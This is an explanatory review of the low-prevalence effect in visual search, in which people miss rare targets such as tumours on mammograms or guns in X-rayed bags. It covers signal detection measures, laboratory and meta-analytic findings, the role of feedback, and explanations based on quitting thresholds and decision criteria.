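# Low target prevalence and missed targets in visual search and screening

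## What target prevalence is and how misses are counted

People searching for something miss a larger share of it when it is rare than when it is common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It concerns anyone who searches through many mostly harmless items for the few that matter, such as airport X-ray officers, radiologists who read screening mammograms, factory inspectors, and, more recently, people who check the output of AI agents.

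Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed about as rare as before. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, without the ordinary workload around them, so half the cases they saw showed cancer. The miss rate in daily work was about 30 per cent, more than double the rate in the session, according to Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

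### The four outcomes

Target prevalence is the share of searched items that contain a target. The target may be a gun in a bag, a tumour on a mammogram or a crack in a machined part. An item either contains a target or does not, and the searcher either reports a target or passes the item as clear, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Searcher reports a target | Searcher passes the item as clear |
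|---|---|---|
| **Item contains a target** | Hit | Miss |
| **Item contains no target** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The miss rate is the share of target-present items that the searcher passes as clear, calculated as misses divided by the sum of hits and misses. The hit rate is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of target-absent items that the searcher reports as containing a target.

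Prevalence determines how many items contain a target, but it has no arithmetical effect on the miss rate, which is calculated only from those items. A searcher who inspected every bag the same way would have the same miss rate whether targets were in half the bags or in one bag in a thousand. If the miss rate rises when the same targets become rare, the searcher must be doing something differently.

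Counting misses requires knowing which items contained targets. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows because he or she put them there. In a clinic, as Wolfe points out, a patient with a missed cancer may leave without the researcher ever learning of it. Screening programmes find some of these cancers by following up the women they have cleared. Airport checkpoints log only the guns they find, so a missed gun usually leaves no record.

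### Sensitivity and criterion

A searcher may miss a target because it looks too much like its surroundings, or may see some sign of it but want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence, has a separate measure for each cause.

Signal detection theory assumes that every item arouses some suspicion in the searcher. The amount varies from item to item but is higher on average for items with targets, so it is modeled as two overlapping bell curves, one for items with targets and one for items without. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the searcher can tell targets from non-targets. It is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the searcher starts to say "present", measured from the midpoint between the peaks.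 A positive c means the searcher is conservative and requires a good deal of evidence, while a negative c means the searcher is liberal.

Both come from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For 50 per cent it gives 0, for 84 per cent about 1, and for 16 per cent about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe the calculation methods in detail in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

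A searcher with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false alarm rate of 16 per cent has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. A colleague with a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2.3 per cent also has a d' of 2, but a c of 1. The colleague misses three times as many targets but is just as good at telling them from everything else, so training the colleague to tell them apart better would be the wrong remedy.

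In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked ten people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. When a tool appeared on half the trials, these observers missed 10 per cent of the tools and raised false alarms on 0.70 per cent of the other trials. When a tool appeared on 2 per cent of trials, they missed 31 per cent and raised false alarms on 0.06 per cent. Calculated from these averages, d' is about 3.7 in both conditions, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. By these measures, the observers could tell tools from the other objects equally well in both conditions, but were much less inclined to report a tool when tools were rare.

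The false alarm rate of 0.06 per cent in that calculation amounts to about six false alarms by ten people over 9,800 trials. Half as many would raise d' to 3.9, and twice as many would lower it to 3.5, so the calculation could easily miss a small real change in sensitivity. If a searcher raises no false alarms at all, z has no finite value, and researchers have to add a small correction to calculate d'. The criterion describes which way a person's answers lean, but not why. Fleck and Mitroff thought that many of their observers had noticed the tool and pressed the "absent" key too fast.

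In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate rather than d', and "specificity" means the correct rejection rate. A radiologist who becomes more willing to call women back for further tests gains sensitivity in the medical sense, even though d' may well stay the same. From here on, "sensitivity" means d'.

### How rare the targets are

In most laboratory studies of visual search, the target is present on 50 per cent of trials. In some, where the task is to locate the target or judge some feature of it, it is present on every trial. Prevalence is much lower in screening mammography. Wolfe gives three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America (0.3 to 0.4 per cent), and Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, put it at about 0.5 per cent.

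Some larger and newer counts are higher. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2023) covers 458,175 American examinations with a technique that images the breast in slices. Radiologists found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 screens and missed 0.8, for a prevalence of about 0.66 per cent. In Norway's national programme, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports 5.9 cancers per 1,000 found at screening and a further 1.8 found between screening rounds. Some of those later cancers would not have been visible on the earlier image, so not all of them were missed by the reader. By any of these counts, a radiologist reads well over a hundred mammograms for each one with cancer. Particular signs of cancer are rarer still. According to Mitroff and Biggs, architectural distortion, a disturbance in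 the pattern of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05 per cent of cases.

Target prevalence is even lower at airports. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs security at US airports, found 6,678 firearms at its checkpoints in 2024. It screened more than 904 million people that year, so it found one firearm for every 135,383 travellers, a rate of about 0.0007 per cent (TSA, 2025). An officer who checked the bags of 1,000 travellers a shift would find one roughly every 135 shifts. The true prevalence must be somewhat higher, because the count excludes guns that officers missed. Real bombs are so much rarer that their prevalence for any one officer is practically zero.

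Factory inspection has no typical defect rate. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) draws on inspection research covering aircraft fuselages, printed circuits, food and nuclear weapons, and there is little reason to expect the rate to be the same for all of these.

Researchers knowingly use a higher target prevalence in the laboratory than is found in the clinic, because realistic rates would require too many cases. To show a radiologist 50 cancers at a prevalence of 0.35 per cent, an experimenter would need more than 14,000 mammograms. Wolfe notes that a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year, but not in an afternoon. Speed and colleagues designed their study to resemble a live checkpoint, but they put bombs or bomb parts in 99 of each officer's 1,000 bags. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence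 effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications on the subject and counted anything from 1 to 30 per cent as low prevalence. Even 1 per cent is more than a thousand times the rate at which American officers find guns. Claims about checkpoints therefore rest on extrapolation unless the data were collected at checkpoints.

A miss rate measured from a few targets is imprecise. At 2 per cent prevalence, a session of 1,000 trials contains 20 targets, so each miss adds five percentage points to a person's miss rate.

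### Share missed and number missed

The number of missed targets is the number of items times the prevalence times the miss rate. When prevalence falls a long way, the number of missed targets nearly always falls too, even if the miss rate rises.

If 10,000 items are searched at 50 per cent prevalence, 5,000 of them contain targets, and searchers with a miss rate of 7 per cent miss 350. At 1 per cent prevalence, 100 contain targets, and searchers with a miss rate of 30 per cent miss 30. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found these two miss rates in their 2005 laboratory experiment. The share missed is more than four times as high at 1 per cent prevalence, but the number missed is less than a tenth as large.

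The share of targets missed shows how likely a particular bomb is to get past the checkpoint, while the number missed shows how many faulty parts will reach customers this year. Measuring the effect of rarity itself requires comparing misses over the same number of targets. At 1 per cent prevalence, the searchers missed 30 targets out of 100. They would have missed 7 if they had kept their 7 per cent miss rate, so the low-prevalence effect accounts for the other 23.

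Ignoring false alarms, the items cleared by the searcher in the first case include 350 targets among 5,350 items, or 6.5 per cent. In the second case, they include 30 among 9,930, or 0.3 per cent. A cleared item is much less likely to be a target in the second case, even though the searching was worse. People who judge a search by how rarely missed targets turn up later will therefore tend to rate searches for rare targets highly.

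The share of targets missed and the share of all screens that are misses can be mixed up in published figures. In the American benchmarks for breast screening, radiologists had a hit rate of 87.4 per cent, so they missed 12.6 per cent of cancers. The same paper gives a "false-negative rate" of 0.8 per 1,000 screens, or 0.08 per cent. This rate is much lower because it divides the same missed cancers by all the women screened, rather than only those who had cancer.

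False alarms, by contrast, are numerous at low prevalence even when their rate is modest. In those benchmarks, radiologists flagged 83 of every 1,000 screens as abnormal to find fewer than six cancers. This is one reason an ideal searcher, too, would require more evidence when targets are rare.

### Vigilance, reader studies and baggage

Psychologists first saw the problem in people who kept watch. In 1948 Mackworth published a study of Royal Air Force radar operators, who watched a hand move round a clock-like dial and had to report its occasional jumps. According to Speed and colleagues, the operators began to miss more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes. In the late 1960s Colquhoun and Baddeley varied how often the signals came, and Wolfe cites their work as a reason to expect that people are more likely to miss rare targets.

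Radiologists came to the question of prevalence through their own research methods. In a reader study, radiologists interpret a prepared set of images. Disease is usually far more common in that set than in a clinic, because a study with realistic prevalence would need too many images. If readers do worse when disease is rare, such a study overestimates how well they perform in the clinic. Early work by Kundel raised this possibility, but later laboratory studies gave mixed results, according to Caruso and colleagues. Baggage screening became a wide public concern after the attacks of September 2001, and this led psychologists who study visual search to take up the question. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Wolfe and his colleagues with being the first in visual cognition to explore it.

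They could not simply apply the answer from the vigilance studies to search, because the tasks differ in how long the observer has to look. In a meta-analysis of 42 vigilance studies that Speed and colleagues describe, signals lasted between two milliseconds and a second and a half, so someone who looks away at the wrong moment misses the signal and cannot go back to it. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the officer moves on, and even where the belt runs continuously the officer can stop it or send it back, so a lapse of attention need not become a miss. Because the searcher decides when to stop looking, giving up too early is a possible cause of misses in search, with no real counterpart in vigilance tasks.

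The two literatures also make different comparisons. The classic vigilance finding is a difference between the same person's early and later performance in one watch. The low-prevalence effect is a difference between performance when targets are rare and when they are common, and it could be just as large in the first five minutes as in the last.

The distinction matters for how airports schedule shifts. When Speed and colleagues wrote, TSA officers worked at the X-ray screen for no more than 30 minutes at a time. The origin of that limit was unclear, but people asked about it often cited vigilance research. In tasks of constant monitoring, performance often declines within the first 10 to 15 minutes. In bag screening and inspection, some studies found a decline that fast, some found a slower one, and several found none.

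## Laboratory experiments on rare targets

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested whether rarity alone makes people miss targets. People with no screening experience looked for a target object against a noisy background, in displays that loosely imitated X-ray images of luggage. They answered "present" or "absent" and learned after every trial whether they were right. The experimenters changed how often a target appeared but kept the task the same.

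When prevalence fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 per cent to 30 per cent, and observers answered "absent" more quickly. Fleck and Mitroff report that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner attributed the misses to this speed. Repeated correct "absent" answers led observers to shorten their searches until they gave up in less time than it took, on average, to find a target.

When Wolfe's team compared equal numbers of targets from the low- and high-prevalence conditions, observers still missed more of the rare ones. This suggests that the effect is not just due to lack of practice, where people miss rare targets because they have seen too few to learn what they look like.

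Fleck and Mitroff's tool search closely followed the same design and included a block at 10 per cent prevalence. Observers missed 19 per cent of the tools in that block, roughly midway between their miss rates at 50 and 2 per cent prevalence. The miss rate therefore seems to rise gradually as targets become rarer, with no sharp threshold. Misses again followed faster responses, with observers in the 2 per cent block answering about 231 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit.

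Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested the effect again in 2007, using X-ray images of bags, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Observers missed 20 per cent of the targets at 50 per cent prevalence and 46 per cent at 2 per cent prevalence. The bags were evidently harder to search than the 2005 displays, because the miss rate was high even when targets were common. The increase of 26 percentage points was close to the earlier 23, but the miss rate only slightly more than doubled, whereas in 2005 it had more than quadrupled. The claim that people miss rare targets "four times as often" therefore does not hold for every task. The team also tried seven ways to reduce misses, and only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

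Other experimenters have since found the effect in many kinds of task. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list searches for letters, for moving targets, and for signs of disease in mammograms and photographs of skin. They also list the search for a horizontal line among vertical ones, which is surprising because such a line stands out at a glance.

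### The pooled results

In July 2026 Caruso and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. To be included, a study had to compare low prevalence with a medium level of 40 to 60 per cent and supply enough data to calculate d' and c.

Criteria from different experiments are hard to compare directly, so Caruso and colleagues converted each effect to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation across observers, with a slight correction for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative g for the criterion means that observers demanded more evidence when targets were rare.

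For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Psychologists usually call a g of 0.8 large. If the criteria are normally distributed, a g of −1.80 means that the average observer at low prevalence is more conservative than about 96 per cent of observers at medium prevalence. However, g cannot be converted into a miss rate, and even a modest shift in criterion produces a large g when the observers in an experiment are very alike.

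For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The interval is compatible with no change and rules out a large average loss.

Those intervals are for the average over all studies, but Caruso and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, which show where the result of a new study is likely to fall. For the criterion, the prediction interval runs from −3.50 to −0.10, so a new experiment should find a shift in the same direction as the average, but it could be nearly twice as large or close to zero. For sensitivity, the interval runs from −0.66 to 0.92, so sensitivity may well rise or fall in a particular task. About 64 per cent of the variation in the criterion results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

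The figure of 1.80 is probably too high. Small studies reported larger criterion shifts than big ones, as would happen if journals had rejected small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a likelier cause, and point out that a few missing null results could hardly overturn so large an effect. Their argument supports the direction of the effect better than its size, since the larger, more precise studies found the smallest shifts. However, the researchers say they understated the effect by treating scores from the two conditions as coming from separate people when a paper did not report how closely the same person's scores were related.

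Missing data are a further weakness. Caruso and colleagues identified roughly 140 effects that met their criteria but could use fewer than half, because the necessary data were neither reported in the papers nor available elsewhere. They also considered only published, peer-reviewed work in English. Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2 and 5 per cent. The inclusion rules excluded prevalence below 1 per cent, which few experimenters have tested.

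An earlier synthesis by Horowitz, *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), covered 37 effects from 13 publications and reached the same main conclusion, that rarity shifts the criterion but not sensitivity. Horowitz found smaller shifts for simulated baggage than for simple shapes, whereas Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between image types and had too few studies of shapes to assess those. Effects from the same publication tend to resemble each other. Caruso and colleagues adjusted for this, but Horowitz described no such adjustment, so a few papers may have had too much influence on his comparison. Some of the disagreement may also arise because Caruso and colleagues could not get the data from all of his studies.

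### How rare is rare

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when the gap between the two prevalence levels was wider. The shift was 0.054 standard deviations larger for each extra percentage point, or about half a standard deviation larger for every ten points.

Percentage points are a poor guide when prevalence is very low, though. A fall from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes targets twenty times rarer but widens the gap by less than two points, which would add only 0.1 standard deviations on the fitted line. The gaps in the pooled studies ran from 25 to 48 points, so they do not justify extending the line to targets as rare as guns in cabin bags.

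An experiment on road hazards suggests that the increase in misses depends more on the ratio between two prevalence levels than on the difference between them. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashboard camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether they had seen a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. After each answer, the screen showed whether it was correct. Sixteen people missed 18.2 per cent of hazards when half the clips contained one and 39.7 per cent when 4 per cent did. Another 32 people missed 36.6 per cent at 10 per cent prevalence and 56.9 per cent at 1 per cent. Prevalence fell by 46 points in the first comparison and 9 in the second, but both drops made hazards roughly ten times rarer and raised the miss rate by about 20 points. The miss rate at 1 per cent prevalence is uncertain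 because each person saw only five hazards at that level.

When prevalence was 4 rather than 50 per cent, c was higher (0.99 against 0.24), but the difference in d' (2.53 against 2.31) was too small to be reliable. The false alarm rate was 1.4 per cent, down from 8.6. Kosovicheva and colleagues acknowledge that very low false alarm rates can distort d', but argue that the distortion would make d' look too low when hazards are rare. It could therefore hide an improvement in sensitivity, but not a loss. They also repeated the check for lack of practice. In the first 40 trials at 50 per cent prevalence, which contained about 20 hazards, people missed 18.9 per cent of the hazards, less than half the miss rate for the 20 hazards in the rare condition.

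Demanding more evidence when hazards are rare need not be a mistake. Decision theory gives the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors as low as possible:

c = (1/d') × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

Here p is the target prevalence and ln the natural logarithm. If both errors are equally serious, the best criterion is 0 at 50 per cent prevalence and, with a d' of 2.53, about 1.26 at 4 per cent. The observers' criterion shifted in that direction, but only to 0.99. If a miss is 24 times as serious as a false alarm, however, the best criterion at 4 per cent is 0 again, and 0.99 is much too conservative. The experiments measure the shift, but whether it does harm depends on how serious each error is, which an airport has to consider even though an experimenter can leave it out.

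### Feedback and the opposite effect

In most early experiments, observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe ran a search that closely resembled the 2007 one but gave no feedback, and they found a smaller prevalence effect. For more than a decade, this comparison between two separate studies was the main evidence that feedback mattered.

Caruso and colleagues compared studies with and without trial-level feedback across their whole collection. The criterion shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies with feedback (b = −0.97, interval −1.86 to −0.08). Subtracting this difference from the overall average of 1.80 gives a rough minimum of 0.8 for studies without feedback, so the pooled effect does not disappear when feedback is absent.

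This result is less secure than the overall shift. The interval almost reaches zero, and the result was one of only two significant findings among 24 such tests, when about one would be expected by chance. But the researchers had predicted it. They found no reliable effect of summary scores given after a block of trials, though all six estimates came from a single publication.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that vary feedback directly. These began with a result that seemed to contradict the low-prevalence effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people dots one at a time, ranging in colour from blue to purple, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. When far fewer did, people began to call more of the in-between dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare,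 people judged more neutral faces threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they objected to more of the ambiguous ones. In signal detection terms, rarity made the criterion more liberal.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people who received feedback after every trial became more conservative as one category grew rare. People tended to become more liberal when making the same judgments without feedback, though this shift was less consistent.

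One explanation for the conservative shift is that people try to balance their misses and false alarms. Suppose someone misses 20 per cent of targets and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of other items. In 100 items at 50 per cent prevalence, that person makes ten misses and ten false alarms. At 5 per cent prevalence, the same rates produce one miss and 19 false alarms. If told of every error, the person would see that nearly all came from saying "present" and would say it less often.

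People without feedback have only their own answers to go by. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, point out that a long run of "no" can mean either that targets are rare or that the observer is saying "no" too often. Someone unsure where blue ends and purple begins may well suspect they are saying "no" too often and start to accept doubtful cases. There is much less reason to wonder what counts as a target when looking for a gun or a letter T. This would explain why the liberal shift is strongest for colours and ethical judgments and inconsistent elsewhere. For example, when people without feedback judged whether two photographs showed the same face, some studies found a liberal shift as mismatches became rare and another found no change.

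### What happens when feedback is removed

Kosovicheva and colleagues ran their road-hazard task with different amounts of feedback, using 16 new people each time.

| Feedback on single answers | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 4% prevalence | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
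| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback on individual answers, neither the miss rate nor the criterion differed reliably between the two prevalence levels, though people did not become more willing to report hazards. This group still saw its overall percentage correct every 60 trials. When people were told only about the hazards they had missed, the prevalence effect was smaller than with full feedback but still present.

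At 4 per cent prevalence, people without feedback missed fewer hazards but made more false alarms. Their false alarm rate, calculated from the average d' and c, was about 6 per cent, compared with the 1.4 per cent reported for people with feedback. In 1,000 clips containing 40 hazards, people with full feedback would make about 16 misses and 13 false alarms, and people with none about 11 misses and 57 false alarms. The explanation by Lyu, Levari and colleagues would predict the near balance of errors in the feedback group. At 50 per cent prevalence, though, that group would make about 91 misses and 43 false alarms, so balancing errors cannot fully explain the results.

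The blood-cell study by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe produced the same pattern with a medical task. Observers saw one white blood cell at a time and decided whether it was a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Blast cells made up half the images at first and then 20 per cent, and nobody told the observers either figure. The final analysis covered 25 novices and 21 professionals who review blood samples, mostly medical technologists. Each person did the task once with feedback and once without.

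With feedback, both groups became more conservative when blast cells became rarer, the professionals less so than the novices. Without feedback, neither group's criterion moved reliably. Among participants who did the part without feedback first, the criterion went from 0.04 to −0.09 for the 13 novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for the nine professionals. The novices' slight liberal shift could easily be chance, but these subgroups were too small to rule out a small shift in either direction. An analysis of both groups together provides better evidence, since the effect of prevalence clearly depended on whether there was feedback.

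A much larger study supports the same conclusion. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 judgments from 803 people who used a phone app to decide whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback, participants were more conservative when 20 per cent of the pictures showed melanoma than when half did. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.34 at the higher prevalence and 0.31 at the lower, so any liberal shift in this task is very small.

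In the cell and skin tasks, people classified a single object in plain view, and in the road task they had a third of a second to look. None of them could give up a search too early, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's observers apparently did. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) used a true search task, in which people looked for a letter T among Ls at 80 and 20 per cent prevalence. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner when there was no target. The 98 people without feedback did neither, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. This suggests that they somewhat widened what they accepted as a T, even though a T is clearly defined.

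### Knowing that targets are rare

Fleck and Mitroff's observers received no feedback either, and their miss rate still tripled, most likely because they did not need feedback to learn that tools were rare. Before every set of 200 trials, they saw a message on the screen giving the prevalence as high, medium or low. In the blood-cell paper, Lyu and colleagues give other cases in which people knew the prevalence without feedback. In an earlier study of the same cells by Trueblood and colleagues, both novices and experts became more conservative without feedback after the experimenters told them the prevalence. The radiologists in Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's mammogram study knew from their own work how rare cancer is.

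Feedback may therefore matter mainly because it teaches observers the prevalence. The road-hazard experiment does not fit this explanation neatly. Kosovicheva and colleagues told everyone in the 4 per cent condition that hazards would be "relatively rare", yet the effect still disappeared without feedback. Perhaps such a vague remark influences observers less than hundreds of confirmed "absent" answers. Or the difference may come from the time available. Fleck and Mitroff's observers could search for less time when told that tools were rare, but people watching a clip of fixed length could not. No experiment described here separates these two explanations.

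### From the laboratory to the workplace

These experiments are good at showing whether prevalence itself causes missed targets, because the same kinds of target appear in both conditions and only the prevalence differs. Routine work at a checkpoint or clinic doesn't allow this comparison. For example, a hospital where disease is more common usually has different patients as well.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to workplaces. Caruso and colleagues argue that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overestimate it, because people at work seldom learn at once whether they were right. But most professionals do not depend on feedback to learn how rare their targets are, which weakens this argument. Radiologists learn it in training and from years of reading normal mammograms, and airport officers already know that bombs are uncommon.

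A criterion that stays the same during an experiment may still be biased. The experiments without feedback show that people often fail to adjust when prevalence changes during a session, but not what criterion they have settled into after years of looking for something rare. In the blood-cell study, professionals who started without feedback had a criterion of 0.37 when half the cells were abnormal, while novices had a criterion close to zero. Lyu and colleagues, who did not know how common blast cells were in the professionals' work, suggest that the professionals brought this tendency to call cells normal from their jobs. If so, the same people could show no low-prevalence effect in an hour's test without feedback and still miss more targets at work because targets are rare there.

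Habits formed with feedback also persist after the feedback stops. In the skin study, people were more conservative after a block of 80 pictures with feedback at low prevalence, and more liberal after one with feedback at high prevalence, whatever the next block contained. Blocks without feedback had no measurable influence on what followed. Wolfe found no sign that the influence faded by the second half of the next block, and it was still present when the blocks were more than two hours apart. Airport officers typically train with frequent targets and full feedback, then move to a checkpoint with rare targets and little feedback, so they might start work more liberal than the checkpoint alone would make them. Wolfe did not test whether the influence survives a change of task or setting, and blocks of 80 pictures are too short to show whether it would last a year.

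The feedback that workplaces do provide rarely covers misses. When an airport officer stops a bag, a colleague opens it and the officer may find out whether the suspicion was right, but a missed gun usually goes unnoticed. On the error-balancing account, hearing mainly about false alarms should make officers more conservative. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect something similar in drivers, who notice each time they brake for nothing and may become slower to react to a real hazard. Kosovicheva and colleagues also tested the reverse arrangement, in which people heard only about their misses, and found a weaker effect than with full feedback.

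## Why searchers miss rare targets

An observer who misses a gun in an X-ray image may have seen it and pressed the wrong key, stopped searching before reaching it, or looked at it and mistaken it for something harmless. Rarity could make any of these errors more common, and researchers cannot distinguish them from the miss rate alone. They have therefore let observers correct their answers, measured response times and tracked eye movements.

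### Pressing the key too soon

Fleck and Mitroff ran their tool search with a second group of ten observers, who could reverse their last answer by pressing the escape key during the next trial. The group without this option missed 10 per cent of tools when they were common and 31 per cent when they were rare. The group with it missed 4 per cent at 50 per cent prevalence and 10 per cent at both 10 and 2 per cent prevalence, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

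The corrections accounted for the difference between the groups. Without them, the second group missed 8, 19 and 27 per cent of tools at the three prevalence levels, much like the first group. Nearly all the corrections (94.4 per cent) reversed a miss. Even observers without the escape key seemed to notice some of their mistakes. After missing a rare tool, they took 161 milliseconds longer over the next display than they had over the one before it, although nobody had told them about the miss. Fleck and Mitroff therefore concluded that the extra misses were mostly slips of action.

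Their data don't rule out another cause, however. Each observer saw only 20 tools in the 2 per cent block, so a group of ten observers could easily fail to show a moderate effect. Between the highest and lowest prevalence, the miss rate rose by 19 percentage points before correction and by 6 after it. If these figures are accurate, slips explain about two-thirds of the rise. The remaining third could be chance or a real effect that the experiment was too small to establish.

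Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let observers correct their answers in a simulated baggage search, but the observers still missed many of the rare targets. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) cite this experiment and two later ones as showing that self-correction reduces misses but does not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

The difference between the two tasks probably explains the conflict. An escape key lets observers correct a miss only if they noticed the target. Fleck and Mitroff's objects stood apart on a white background, and anyone who looked at a hammer among birds and fruit would recognise it. In an X-ray image of a bag, objects overlap and show through one another. An observer who never found the gun, or who took it for part of a hairdryer, has no reason to correct the answer. Slips would therefore make up a large share of the misses when targets are easy to recognise and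 a small share when they are hard.

In their 2007 baggage experiments, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues also tried to slow observers down by giving them "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. The observers slowed down but still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that observers might have waited before starting to search and then pressed the final key as hastily as before, or that keeping track of time might have distracted them. Either is possible, so this result is weaker evidence against slips than the experiments with correction.

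Fleck and Mitroff did not expect their result to apply to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. The observers in their study viewed 1,400 displays and spent less than three seconds on each, on average. Airport officers work nearly as fast, spending three to five seconds on a bag, and Fleck and Mitroff recommended that they be able to reverse the belt.

### A criterion and a quitting threshold

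Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence separately changes the criterion for accepting an object as a target and the quitting threshold, the amount of searching after which the observer gives up. In their model, the observer examines the objects in the display one at a time and applies the criterion to each. If the observer accepts an object as a target, the search ends with the answer "present". Otherwise, the observer moves on to another object, or answers "absent" if the search has reached the quitting threshold.

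When targets are rare, searchers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target and a lower quitting threshold. The stricter criterion makes them reject targets they have looked at, but also reduces false alarms. The lower quitting threshold leaves some targets unexamined and makes "absent" answers faster.

A simpler explanation is that people who give the same answer hundreds of times in a row become hasty and careless, but an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert counts against it. They put a target in 98 per cent of the bags in a simulated baggage search, so that "present" was usually the right answer. If repetition made observers hasty, they should have answered "present" faster and raised more false alarms. They did raise more false alarms, but their "present" answers were no faster than usual, and their rare "absent" answers became much slower.

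The two-threshold model explains both results. Observers who expect a target in nearly every bag accept weaker evidence that one is present, which produces false alarms, and they search longer before giving up, which delays the answer "absent". Wolfe compared this to looking for a can-opener in its usual kitchen drawer. "If something is really rare, you might as well quit searching," he told DOTmed News, but people who are sure the can-opener is there keep looking.

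A habit of pressing one key could also slow the other key a little, so slow "absent" answers do not completely rule out a motor explanation. Wolfe and Van Wert's second experiment provides stronger evidence against one. They made prevalence rise and fall smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time taken to say "absent" changed with prevalence, while sensitivity and the time taken to say "present" did not. If key-pressing habits were responsible, "present" answers should have become slower whenever targets were rare.

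The model may still be too simple, because it assumes that everyone who gives up searching says "absent". In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), people could either click on the target or, if they had not seen it, press a "target present" button. They used the button more when the search was difficult and when targets were common. Some of the false alarms at 98 per cent prevalence may therefore have been guesses based on the odds, rather than cases where observers mistook harmless objects for weapons. At low prevalence, the same kind of guess produces an "absent" response, which is indistinguishable from an ordinary decision to quit.

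### What the eyes miss and what the mind rejects

Peltier and Becker tracked people's eyes as they searched displays, 10 per cent of which contained a target. Observers had never looked directly at the target in 76 per cent of the misses, and had looked at it but failed to report it in the other 24 per cent. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) describe the study in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*.

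These percentages cover all misses at low prevalence, including those that would have happened if targets had been common, so they do not show how much of the increase comes from each cause. Comparing prevalence levels is more useful for that. When targets were rare, Peltier and Becker's observers looked at fewer objects before answering "absent", as a lower quitting threshold would predict. They also spent less time on each non-target and more time on each target.

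Peltier and Becker explained the change in looking times with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves towards one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". When targets are rare, the total starts closer to "not a target". Searchers therefore look away from harmless objects sooner, because dismissing them takes less evidence, and are slower to recognise targets, because accepting them takes more. If the evidence for a target is ambiguous, the total is more likely to reach "not a target" by mistake.

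The decision about each object can produce the low-prevalence effect even without early quitting. In some experiments, a computer shows pictures in rapid succession at a pace observers don't control, so they cannot end the search early. Becker and colleagues note that two research teams also found the effect in such tasks.

Radiologists, by contrast, seem to have looked at the right area in most of their misses, and either did not notice the lesion or judged it harmless. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that in 24 to 36 per cent of missed targets in mammography, the radiologist had not searched the area containing the lesion. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* puts the share at more than a third. These figures can be compared only roughly with the 76 per cent in the laboratory, because looking near a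 lesion is easier than looking directly at a small letter. They also do not show how the share would change if cancer were common.

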